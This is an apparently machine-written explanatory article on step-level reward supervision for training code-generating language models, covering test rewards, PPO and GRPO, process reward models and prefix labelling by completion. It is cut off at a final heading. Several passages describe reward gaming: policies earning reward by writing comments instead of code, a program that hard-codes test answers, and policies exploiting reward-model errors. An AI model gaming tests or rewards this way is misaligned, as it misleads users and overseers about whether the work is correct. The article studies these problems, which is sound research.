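# Step-level supervision of code generation with execution traces and intermediate tests

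## Test-based rewards and why step-level supervision was proposed

Code generation means writing a program from a description of what it should do. Language models learn most of this skill by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text and code. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Success usually means passing a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend execution as the main reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler are available. They say its main difficulty is that the feedback is often sparse.

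Step-level supervision is one response to that difficulty. It scores parts of a program, such as lines, blocks or functions, whereas an ordinary test reward gives the whole program one score. A reward that depends only on the finished program is usually called an outcome reward, and a reward on partial work is called a process reward. Step-level supervision came out of research on mathematics, and its appeal for code comes from two easily confused complaints about test rewards.

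### From tests to a reward

In each round of training, the model receives a problem statement and samples a program token by token. In this setting the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over programs. The program runs against the unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from doing harm. A fixed rule turns the test results into a number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded programs more probable, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

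Tests replaced textual similarity to a reference solution as the way to evaluate generated code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues pointed out that programs with very different text can compute the same function, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher on similarity than correct ones. They released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

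The simplest reward is binary: 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for its baseline. An alternative that gives partial credit is the pass rate, the share of a problem's tests that the program passes.

A small example makes the difference concrete. This function should return the length of the longest run of equal neighbours in a list:

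```
 1  def longest_run(xs):
 2      best = 0
 3      run = 1
 4      for i in range(1, len(xs)):
 5          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
 6              run += 1
 7              best = max(best, run)
 8          else:
 9              run = 1
10      return best
```

| Input | Correct answer | Returned value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,1,2]` | 2 | 2 | pass |
| `[4,4,4]` | 3 | 3 | pass |
| `[]` | 0 | 0 | pass |
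| `[1,2,3]` | 1 | 0 | fail |
| `[5]` | 1 | 0 | fail |

The variable `best` changes only when two neighbours match, so it stays at 0 for a non-empty list with no matching neighbours. The program passes three of five tests, which gives it a pass rate of 0.6. Its binary reward is 0, the same as for a program that does not run.

For evaluation, as opposed to training, the standard measure is pass@k: the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs, with n at least k, and counting the c that pass:

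pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains no correct one. With ten samples and one success, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.41 on the same data and is too low on average. The score depends a lot on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

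### How the reward changes the policy

The optimiser needs a direction in which to move the model's weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of that direction, the policy gradient, as

g = average over t of [ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A_t ]

In code generation, a_t is the token at position t, s_t is the problem statement plus everything written so far, and π(a_t | s_t) is the policy's probability for that token. The gradient term is the change in weights that would make the token more likely in its context. The advantage A_t is how much better the sample did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

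Reusing a batch of samples for several updates with the plain formula often moves the policy much too far. To allow such reuse, Schulman and colleagues proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips it to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with positive advantage is 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it.

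PPO normally also uses a value function, a second model that estimates the reward still to come from any given point. For code, this is roughly the chance that a half-written program will end up passing. PPO computes the advantage from changes in that estimate from one token to the next. If the estimate fell from 0.7 before a line to 0.2 after it, PPO would mainly penalize the tokens in that line. An accurate value function would therefore already do much of what step-level supervision is meant to do.

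Getting an accurate one is the trouble. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raised two objections to the value function in language-model training. It is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and since usually only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train it to be right at every token before that. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, drops the value function altogether. For each problem the policy samples a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i compares its reward r_i with the rest of the group:

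A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one program in a group of eight passes, it receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each failing program receives about −0.4. In the outcome-supervised version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps the policy and a frozen reference copy, which is used for a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the copy. It drops PPO's value model, which saves one of three sets of model weights according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The value model was the only component of PPO that could distinguish one part of an answer from another.

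### Sparsity and coarse credit

Dai and colleagues argue that sparse rewards give the model nothing to learn from a failed program and no guidance about which part of the program was responsible for the result. These two problems are better treated separately, because solving one can leave the other unsolved.

Sparsity means that successes are too rare to learn from. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, sample sixteen programs per problem. If a policy solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, all sixteen programs fail in about 85% of groups (0.99 to the sixteenth power). Every reward then equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls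 this a "silent group". A group in which every program passes is also silent. PPO has the same difficulty, because once its value function has learned to predict failure on a problem, a failed program scores no worse than the baseline.

The brute-force remedy is to keep sampling until a problem has produced at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples for a success probability p, or about 10 samples at a 10% success rate and about 100 at 1%. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, uses less compute. It samples more problems than it needs, discards those whose samples all pass or all fail, and fills the batch with the rest. Training reached the same performance faster with this method. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) rightly notes that this filtering avoids wasted updates without recovering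 anything from the hard problems, which are mostly discarded. Another option is partial credit, which would give `longest_run` 0.6 where the binary rule gives 0, but Li and colleagues found that pass-rate rewards do not reliably improve final performance.

Coarse credit assignment is a problem even when successes are plentiful. Suppose half the programs in a group pass. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and there is no shortage of signal. `longest_run` is one of the failures, so every one of its tokens gets −1. The function header on line 1 and the comparison on line 5 are perfectly good, and they get pushed down exactly as hard as the `best = 0` on line 2. A solution to a harder problem may run to hundreds of tokens, all with the same number. Switching to the pass rate changes the number and still spreads it evenly. (The opposite case exists too: a task with a one-token answer has no credit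 to divide and can still be hopelessly sparse.)

Averaging over many samples partly separates correct code from mistakes. A correct loop header appears in both passing and failing programs, so the positive and negative updates to its probability roughly cancel, while a mistake that occurs mainly in failing programs gets mostly negative updates. This is why training on outcome rewards works, but it is a slow and noisy way to find a bug, and the noise grows with the length of the program.

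It is also not obvious which line is at fault. In `longest_run`, changing line 2 to `best = 1 if xs else 0` makes all five tests pass, and so does changing only line 10 to `return max(best, run) if xs else 0`. Moving line 7 out of the `if`, so that it runs on every iteration, fixes only `[1,2,3]`, although it looks like the natural repair. `[5]` still fails because the loop never starts. Any scheme that scores lines needs a way to choose among these diagnoses.

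### Process supervision in mathematics

The distinction between supervising a result and supervising the steps that lead to it appeared in blog posts before anyone carefully compared the two in language models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made that comparison at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They define outcome-based supervision as supervising only the final result, and process-based supervision as supervising each step of the reasoning, including the last.

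They also trained both kinds of reward model, which are models that score answers. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether an answer will be correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict, after each step, whether the steps so far are correct. No program could check the steps, so human annotators read 1,560 sampled solutions and marked the first major mistake, if any, in each.

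A model trained only on final-answer correctness got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. However, among problems with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. One outcome-trained solution, for example, reached the right number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The step-error rates are imprecise because the annotators disagreed often enough for the two ranges to overlap, but the same pattern held when a reward model picked the best of many samples.

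In the same experiments, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, although it never saw a step label, and matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It apparently learned to recognise bad steps from outcome labels alone, which would weaken the case for step-level supervision. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

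The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made a stronger case for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They moved to MATH, a much harder dataset, and collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions, which they released as PRM800K. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and scores a solution by the product of those probabilities. They tested it by best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions, keeping the one the reward model ranks highest, and checking its final answer. Selection with the PRM solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set and beat selection with the ORM at every N, by a margin that grew with N.

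Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not quite fair, because the two models had learned from different data. They therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and the reward models trained on identical solutions. Process supervision still performed clearly better, which they explain by credit assignment. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" adds little information and an ORM has to infer where the error is, whereas a step label gives its location. They attribute the near-tie in the DeepMind results to scale. In their account, a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the gap opens as step labels accumulate.

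None of this involved training a policy. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the PRM only to choose among its samples, and they said they did not know how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics. Using a PRM as a training reward is riskier because the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) says that PRMs improve credit assignment, but that naively relying on them as the primary reward is problematic for this reason. A more basic doubt is whether code needs process feedback. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Unit tests come much closer to such a measure than anything available in most fields.

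Oversight is a separate motive for process supervision, and its weight also depends on how well tests check correctness. Tests can reward a program that gives the right answers for the wrong reason. For example, a version of `longest_run` that only looked up the five answers above would earn the full reward of 1. Both mathematics papers argue that supervising the steps favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse, and removes some of the incentive to game the outcome.

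Dai and colleagues think this matters less for code, since a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, and they want a PRM mainly to help the policy explore. Their confidence in tests seems too high for thin test suites. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) re-examined HumanEval with more rigorous tests, and measured pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3%, so a fair number of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

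## What counts as a step in a program

Mathematical solutions are already more or less divided into steps. A language model working on a word problem writes one sentence or equation after another, and a reader can check each against those before it. Program text has no such ready-made units, and the formal definition of a process reward model does not supply any. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines one as a function that divides an output into consecutive spans of tokens and assigns a reward to each span. Any division satisfies this definition, including a single span covering the whole output, so an outcome reward model is a trivial process reward model.

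To supervise code step by step, one has to choose what counts as a step. The obvious choice is a line. Dai and colleagues' process reward model (PRM), for example, gives a score at every end-of-line token.

### Why lines fit badly

A step in algebra such as "so 3x = 12" is true or false given the lines above it. But `best = 0` on line 2 of `longest_run` is an instruction, and whether it is a mistake depends on how `best` is used in lines the policy has not yet written.

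Running the unfinished program does not help much. Cutting `longest_run` after each of its first nine lines gives nine prefixes. Those that end at lines 1, 4, 5 and 8 cause syntax errors, because Python expects an indented body after a colon. The other five run but return `None` on every input, since the only `return` is on line 10. All nine prefixes fail all five tests, so the results don't help distinguish promising prefixes from hopeless ones.

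Textual order also differs from execution order. A reader goes through the lines of a proof once, from top to bottom. On the input `[1,2,3]`, a computer executes the lines of `longest_run` in the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 4, 5, 9, 4, 10. Line 7 never runs on that input but runs twice on `[4,4,4]`, so one verdict on line 7 has to cover both cases.

Some lines, such as comments, have no effect that a test could check. Dai and colleagues label a prefix as correct if the policy can complete it into a program that passes the tests. A comment added to a correct prefix therefore also gets a positive label, and a policy in training can collect reward by writing comments instead of code. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues divided each line's reward by the number of lines and gave comments a neutral label of 0. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) similarly excludes blank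 lines and comments from the possible locations of a fault, because they do not affect what the program does. Imports and lines like `else:` are harder to exempt because they do affect behaviour, even though they seldom involve a decision worth scoring.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) object in *FunPRM* that line-by-line scoring can produce hundreds of steps for one program and considerably increase the computation required. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that scoring every line introduces noise and breaks up the syntactic context.

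### Two repairs and no single faulty line

Even a perfect judge of lines would have trouble with `longest_run`, because changing either line 2 or line 10 is enough to fix it. Line 2 is therefore wrong only if line 10 stays as it is.

The two repairs correspond to two ideas of what `best` should hold. If it should hold the longest run so far, it should be 1 as soon as the list has an element, and line 2 is the mistake. If it should hold the longest run of at least two equal neighbours, 0 is the right starting value, the loop is correct, and line 10 is the mistake because it ignores runs of length one. The code is compatible with both ideas, and more tests would not show which is right because both repaired programs are correct.

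In its ideal form, the labelling rule of Dai and colleagues does identify a single line as the error. Lines 1 to 9 can still become a correct program if the right line 10 follows, so the rule labels every prefix up to line 9 as correct and places the error at line 10. In general, the rule places an error at the line after which no continuation can make the program correct, which may be long after the line that most programmers would fix.

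Blaming the later line has an advantage in training. The policy writes from left to right, so its context at line 2 is the same whether the program will end with the good line 10 or the bad one. Penalizing `best = 0` there makes both programs less likely, including the correct one, while penalizing `return best` after the first nine lines affects only incorrect programs. But if the policy almost always ends such programs with `return best`, it will rarely write a correct ending after `best = 0`, and discouraging line 2 fixes the problem faster. A sensible label for line 2 therefore depends on how the policy tends to continue the program as well as on the code.

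Real bugs show the same ambiguity. Researchers conventionally treat the lines changed by the programmer's own patch as the faulty ones, as *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* explains. Under this convention, the faulty line in `longest_run` would depend on who fixed it. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) examined the convention on SWE-bench Verified, which contains reported bugs from real Python repositories, and Defects4J, which contains Java bugs. Where a model had produced at least two successful patches for the same bug, the patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. The changed lines agreed more often than not, so the choice of faulty lines is not arbitrary. But patches from one model probably resemble each other more than patches by different programmers would, so these figures may understate the disagreement.

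An older study of an automatic repair tool for Java, *Ultra-Large Repair Search Space with Automatically Mined Templates* (2017), found test-passing patches in at least two places in the code for 41 of 77 bugs, and in five or more places for 11 of them. This is weaker evidence, because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong.

Sometimes a program has no faulty line because the mistake is missing code. *From Finding to Fixing* reports that the patch consists only of new lines in 28.8% of tasks on one of its two benchmarks and 20.0% on the other. In such cases, fault localization studies usually use a neighbouring line instead. This is acceptable for showing a programmer where to look, but as a training label it would penalize a line that may be correct.

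### Blocks and functions

The alternatives to lines are mostly larger, and each makes something checkable that a line does not.

| Unit | What becomes checkable | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Variable values where it starts and ends | Which statement inside it failed |
| Function | Its output for a given input, and its fit with its stated purpose | Everything inside the function |
| Plan or reasoning | Whether the approach is sound | Mistakes in turning it into code |
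| Whole attempt | The results of all the tests | The place of the mistake |
| Agent action | The response of the environment | The worth of actions that only gather information |

A block is a group of statements that belong together, such as the body of a loop. Blocks end at points where the variables have values worth inspecting, and a computer can inspect them exactly. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), which trains models to reason about what code does when it runs, checks a model's claims about intermediate values by running the program with extra instructions that record the actual values, so its judgments are correct by construction. GPT-4o, judging the same claims without running the code, was right 72.6% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 64.8% of the time.

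These checks establish what value a variable has, not what value it should have. A check can correctly report that `best` is 0 after the loop when `longest_run` is given `[1,2,3]`, even though the program is wrong. Judging whether the value is correct requires an expected value, such as one from a reference solution or a stated intention. Blocks are also nested, so a rule for dividing a program into steps has to pick a level. In `longest_run`, for example, the `if` is inside the `for`, which is inside the function.

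Functions look more natural, because programmers already use them to separate one job from another. Models do not reliably write them, though, so Zhang and colleagues use a "Chain-of-Function" prompt that tells the model to move repeated operations and self-contained calculations into separate functions. The main function comes first, the helpers follow it, and no function is nested in another. Each function opens with a docstring (text that describes its purpose), and the main function's docstring explains the choice of algorithm. Each function counts as one step. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) had proposed the same unit two months earlier.

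In one of their examples, the task is to find the median of two sorted arrays. The first step is a main function that sets out a binary search for where to split the arrays. The second is a helper that fetches the four values around a proposed split, with special values for the edges. The third is a helper that checks whether the split is right and, if not, which way to move it.

FunPRM's reward model reads the program up to the end of each function and estimates the chance that it will lead to a correct solution. For a program with T functions, the overall score is the average of these estimates:

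score = (1/T) · [ f(s_1) + f(s_2) + … + f(s_T) ]

Here s_t is the program up to the end of function t, and f is the reward model. Zhang and colleagues take its training labels from sampled completions, then correct the labels using the test results of finished programs. Averaging the step scores penalizes a low score less than taking their product, as Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics. Step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 and a product of 0.08. The choice of averaging is a little surprising, because a program needs all its functions to work.

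The docstrings may matter as much as the cuts. A docstring records what the code is meant to do, and `longest_run` has no such record. If it had begun with "`best` holds the longest run so far", a judge would have had grounds to blame line 2. Functions also have their own inputs and outputs, so in principle each could have its own tests. FunPRM does not test functions separately, and putting the main function first makes this harder, since the first prefix calls helpers that the model has not yet written.

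FunPRM depends on programs having several functions. Zhang and colleagues counted the functions in solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Harder problems generally led to more functions, which suggests that the number of functions increases with the amount of logic. But o4-mini solved some of the hard problems with a single function, and such a program has only one step. Zhang and colleagues say that their method effectively becomes an outcome reward model without the Chain-of-Function prompt, and the same is true for any one-function program written with the prompt.

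This limitation matters because when a short program solves a hard problem, the difficulty is often in one formula or one boundary condition, and a step label would be most useful there. For example, `longest_run` is a single function, so function-level scoring can show only that it is probably wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* makes the general point that scoring each function dilutes the dense signal that people wanted from PRMs.

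### Scoring the reasoning instead of the code

Many models write out their reasoning before the program, and this reasoning divides into steps much as a mathematical solution does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) observe that "step" has no consistent definition in code generation, where others have used lines, tokens and pieces of reasoning. *CodePRM* uses pieces of reasoning, which it calls thoughts.

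Their training data comes from a tree search. A model proposes several first thoughts about the problem, then several continuations of each, and at various points turns a chain of thoughts into a program. Each thought's label is the average pass rate of all the programs that descend from it. In their example, a thought that led to programs with pass rates of 0.52, 0.00 and 0.10 gets a label of 0.21.

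Unlike the mathematical PRMs, CodePRM takes the finished program and the error messages from running it as input, along with the problem and the thoughts, and it scores each thought. Li, Dai and colleagues found that a PRM trained in the usual way, without the program or its results, was no better than chance at selecting among solutions. They explain that a step in mathematics often contains a partial result, whereas a thought about code tends to be abstract, such as a choice of algorithm or data structure, and is hard to connect with a particular failure. The failed PRM also used right-or-wrong labels instead of pass rates, so the comparison changed two things. But in a separate comparison the type of label made little difference to how many problems were fully solved, and general-purpose models also judged thoughts better when given the program and error messages. The missing execution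 feedback therefore probably explains most of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues argue that CodePRM is not really a process reward model (PRM). They say the standard definition requires a PRM to be able to score a partial solution, which CodePRM cannot do because a partial program has no execution results. However, CodePRM does fit the definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, which starts from a complete output and assigns rewards to its parts.

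The practical side of the objection is more important. A scorer that needs a finished program cannot guide the policy while it writes, and it needs tests to run when a user asks for code. FunPRM has neither limitation. In training, however, the program is complete and the tests are available before rewards are assigned. Seeing the later lines is then an advantage, because `best = 0` is much easier to judge with line 10 in view.

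*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also scores the reasoning, but without dividing it into steps. Its reward model gives the whole text one score, based on whether its facts are right, whether it has gaps or redundant steps, and whether it is coherent. To train this model, Fan, Zhang and colleagues had a larger model write a piece of reasoning and then produce improved versions of it and damaged ones, for instance with a factual error inserted. The reward model learned to score the better version of each pair above the worse one. "Process" here means the reasoning as a whole, not partial work. A long chain of reasoning with one bad step gets a single mediocre score, which doesn't show which step was bad.

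Any method that scores reasoning also has to assume that the program follows from it. A sensible plan for `longest_run` would be to go through the list, track the current run and remember the longest. That plan is correct even though the program is wrong, so the error is not in the reasoning. Fan and colleagues call this the reasoning-implementation gap. They found good reasoning followed by code that failed over something as small as a missing import, and flawed reasoning followed by code that happened to pass. Their training method counts the reasoning score only if the program passes its tests, which guards against rewarding good-sounding reasoning when the code fails but cannot catch code that passes despite flawed reasoning.

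Judging reasoning is also difficult. Fan and colleagues assembled 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning, after discarding cases where the code did not follow the stated plan. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the good reasoning higher in 62.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### Whole attempts and agent actions

A step can also be a whole attempt at the problem. In *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about a problem, writes a complete program, runs it, criticizes the result and tries again, pursuing several approaches at once. Each round is one step, and its score combines test results, measurements such as running time, and the model's own critique. Since every step ends in a complete program, the tests can always be run, and the model can abandon an approach instead of patching it.

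Yu and colleagues also found that scoring whole attempts worked better than scoring individual lines. These were lines of reasoning text, so the experiment didn't test labels on the program itself, and its result isn't evidence against using lines of code as steps.

Comparing two consecutive attempts sometimes shows where the mistake is, which an attempt-level score alone does not. If the second attempt at `longest_run` changes only line 10 and passes, the change to that line is a repair. This works only when the model makes small changes, but Yu and colleagues designed their method to encourage large ones.

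Steps have the clearest boundaries in coding agents, which work on a repository by searching it, opening and editing files, and running commands. Each action is separate and produces an observation. A failed command or an edit that breaks the build is easy to detect. But many useful actions don't change the code. Opening the right file may be the decisive move in fixing a bug, yet it changes no test result.

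### The case for lines

Despite these drawbacks, some methods still use lines as steps, partly because lines are very easy to find. Newlines separate them in Python, Java and C alike, while splitting a program into blocks or functions takes a parser for each language, and the parser may reject the broken programs that most need a diagnosis. Using lines also doesn't restrict how the policy writes code or require a special prompt, and it can divide a program that has only one function.

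The objection that a program can have hundreds of steps applies less to scoring than to labeling. Dai and colleagues built their PRM from PPO's value function, which already produces an estimate at every token, so a single pass over the program scores every line. Producing the training labels takes more compute, which they reduce by searching for the first bad prefix instead of testing every prefix.

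It also helps that a line score of this kind estimates how likely the program so far is to lead to a correct solution, so nobody has to decide whether a single line such as `best = 0` is true. A sharp drop in the score from one line to the next suggests where to look for a mistake.

Line-based steps still depend on layout. Python allows `best = 0; run = 1` on one line, and the repaired `return` could be spread over four. Since Dai and colleagues divide the reward by the number of lines, such choices slightly change how much each part of the program counts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* favors models that learn their own step boundaries or score code at several scales at once, with small rewards for syntax on each line and larger ones for the logic of a block. A function or a whole attempt is too coarse for assigning blame to a single statement, as `longest_run` requires. Of the units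 that are fine enough, the line takes the least work to use.

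## Labelling partial programs by completing them and running the tests

Running a prefix alone gives no useful label, so the usual approach is to have the policy write the rest. If the finished program passes the tests, the prefix was at least good enough to build on. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) used such completions instead of human annotators to label partial solutions in mathematics and coding. Dai and colleagues at ByteDance used the same idea to label every line of a program.

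### The search for the first lost prefix

Call a prefix lost if the policy cannot turn it into a program that passes. The procedure looks for the shortest lost prefix:

1. The policy writes a program of T lines. At first, all T lines are in question.
2. Take the prefix that ends at the middle of the lines in question.
3. The policy writes up to K = 20 completions of that prefix. Each resulting program runs against the problem's unit tests, and sampling stops as soon as one passes all of them.
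4. If one passes, the first lost prefix must be longer, so only the later lines stay in question. If all 20 fail, record this prefix as lost and keep only the earlier lines in question.
5. When no lines are left, every prefix shorter than the shortest recorded failure gets the label +1, and that prefix and all longer ones get −1.

On `longest_run`, with a policy that finds a working ending at least once in 20 tries, the search goes like this:

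| Prefix tested | Result | Lines still in question |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–5 | A completion passes | 6–10 |
| Lines 1–8 | A completion passes | 9–10 |
| Lines 1–9 | A completion passes | 10 |
| Lines 1–10 | All fail | none |

The last prefix is the whole program, so the policy has nothing left to add and the tests fail as before. Lines 1 to 9 get +1 and only line 10 gets −1. The search uses at most 80 completions, compared with 200 for testing all ten prefixes 20 times each. The gap widens with program length. A 100-line program needs at most seven tested prefixes, or 140 completions, while checking every line could take 2,000.

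The binary search comes from work on mathematical reasoning. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to reduce the number of completions needed to find the first error in M steps from order kM to order k log M, where k is the number of completions per tested prefix. They also stored the completions in a tree so that later searches could start from wrong answers found in earlier ones. With the same compute, the two changes together produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step.

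Binary search saves less on a short program than it would in the worst case, because sampling stops at the first completion that passes. If half of all completions from a good prefix pass, the policy needs about two tries to get a pass from each good prefix. Binary search on `longest_run` then takes about 26 completions, and checking every line takes about 38. Binary search saves the most on long programs that go wrong early, where checking every line would run 20 completions from each of the many prefixes that contain the error.

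Making training data this way still takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues had about 30,000 coding problems, and they sampled programs from four checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) spread over an earlier training run, so that the labels would cover the kinds of code a policy writes at different stages. Labelling even one 30-line program per problem from each checkpoint could require 12 million completions. They list the computation required among the method's limitations, but they also found that the trained policy kept improving as they labelled more programs per problem.

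### Recoverable is not the same as correct

A label of +1 means that this policy completed the program so that it passed the tests within 20 tries, but the lines it started from may still be wrong. For example, `best = 0` gets +1 in the search above because the policy can compensate for it on line 10.

Now suppose that a weaker policy always follows `best = 0` with the same loop and `return best`. It then can't complete any prefix from line 2 onward into a program that passes the tests. The search tests lines 5, 2 and 1, and places the error at line 2. Eight of the program's ten labels change, although its text is the same. In the data pooled from the four checkpoints, the same prefix can therefore get −1 from an early checkpoint and +1 from a later one if each checkpoint completes its own programs, as the algorithm specifies.

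One model can complete programs that another model wrote. Zhang and colleagues trained FunPRM on programs by three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, but used only one of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to write the completions. A sound plan by o4-mini will get a low label if Qwen3-Coder cannot carry it out.

A strong policy causes the opposite error. Python lets a later definition of a function replace an earlier one, so a policy could write a second, correct `longest_run` below the broken one, and even the ten-line prefix would get +1. A policy could rescue almost any Python prefix this way, so the label is informative only because policies rarely write such code. In mathematical reasoning, however, models often go back over their own work. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that this reflection makes the labels of wrong steps too favourable. It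 proposes correcting for this, then refining the labels over several rounds so that they do not depend on one fixed policy. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) took 1,000 steps from the human-labelled PRM800K dataset and found that some of the steps marked wrong still led to at least one correct answer.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, shows that a step can lower the chance of success without being a mistake. Its Pivotal Token Search samples completions to estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of text, and keeps splitting the stretch until it isolates the single tokens that change that chance sharply. For code, a completion succeeds if it passes a test suite. Many of the tokens the search finds are not errors. In one algebra problem, cross-multiplying and multiplying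 both sides by each denominator are equally valid, but the model reaches the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying.

A programmer looking for a bug would not want a valid line flagged because a model tends to fail after it. But for training that model, flagging the line is arguably right, since training is supposed to make success more likely. PPO's value function is also meant to estimate the likelihood of success, and Dai and colleagues describe their labels as a "hard" form of value estimation. A label can become wrong once the policy changes, because the policy that later trains on it may easily complete a prefix that an early checkpoint could not.

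### What twenty tries can miss

One passing completion proves that the prefix is recoverable, provided the tests are sound. Twenty failures are much weaker evidence that it is unrecoverable. If each completion passes with probability p, all 20 fail with probability (1 − p)^20, which is about 1% for p = 0.2 but 36% for p = 0.05. At p = 0.05, it would take 90 completions to bring that probability down to 1%.

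Sampling errors therefore only change labels from +1 to −1, and they occur mostly on the hardest problems. On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, a good first line has an 82% chance of being labelled −1.

This may be part of the reason why Dai and colleagues got better results from less data. They sorted programs into those that passed immediately, those that failed but had a recoverable prefix, and those for which the search found no recoverable prefix. Training the reward model only on the second group gave the best policy, which scored 29.8% on LiveCodeBench. Using all the data gave 26.9%, below the 28.2% of a policy trained with no process reward model. Their explanation is that when every program for a problem passes, or every one fails, the reward model can memorise the outcome for that problem and learns little about the code. I think label noise may also contribute,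 because a hard problem can produce 20 failures by chance even when a prefix is recoverable, and the program is then labelled as having none.

Other groups filter similarly. Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for the model, and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes keeping only questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. *SCAN* (2025), on mathematics, generates completions only for solutions with a wrong final answer and combines this with a training method that tolerates noisy labels.

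Binary search makes each error affect more labels. Suppose that completions of `longest_run` pass with probability 0.05 from each of the prefixes ending at lines 5, 8 and 9. Each check then has a 64% chance of finding a passing completion, and the search reaches line 10 only if all three checks do, which has a 26% chance. If the pass probability is 0.2, that chance rises to 97%. If the first check fails by bad luck, the search moves to lines 1 to 4 and never checks lines 6 to 9. Even with no further error, it places the fault at line 5, the harmless comparison `if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:`, and lines 5 to 9 all get the wrong label. Conversely, if a weak test suite passes a wrong completion, every line up to the end of that prefix gets +1.

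The search also assumes that a lost prefix stays lost as the program grows. This is true by definition for the ideal label, which depends on whether any continuation would work. If a continuation works after line 6, then line 6 followed by that continuation works after line 5. But the chance that the policy finds a working continuation can rise as lines are added. A policy that seldom generates code to count the current run might fail 20 times after line 2, then succeed half the time once line 3 has introduced `run`. A search that tests line 2 would label everything after it as lost, while one that tests line 5 first would never test line 2.

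Such rises do occur. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* plots the chance of success after every token of a solution to one mathematics problem, estimating each value from 529 completions. The chance starts at 0.31, the word "negative" turns likely failure into likely success, and a token soon afterwards puts the solution at risk again. The report's own binary search is therefore guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction. Checking every line would itself catch some of these errors, because a success from a longer prefix proves that all the shorter ones were recoverable too. Binary search is faster but loses most of this cross-checking.

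### One success or the share of successes

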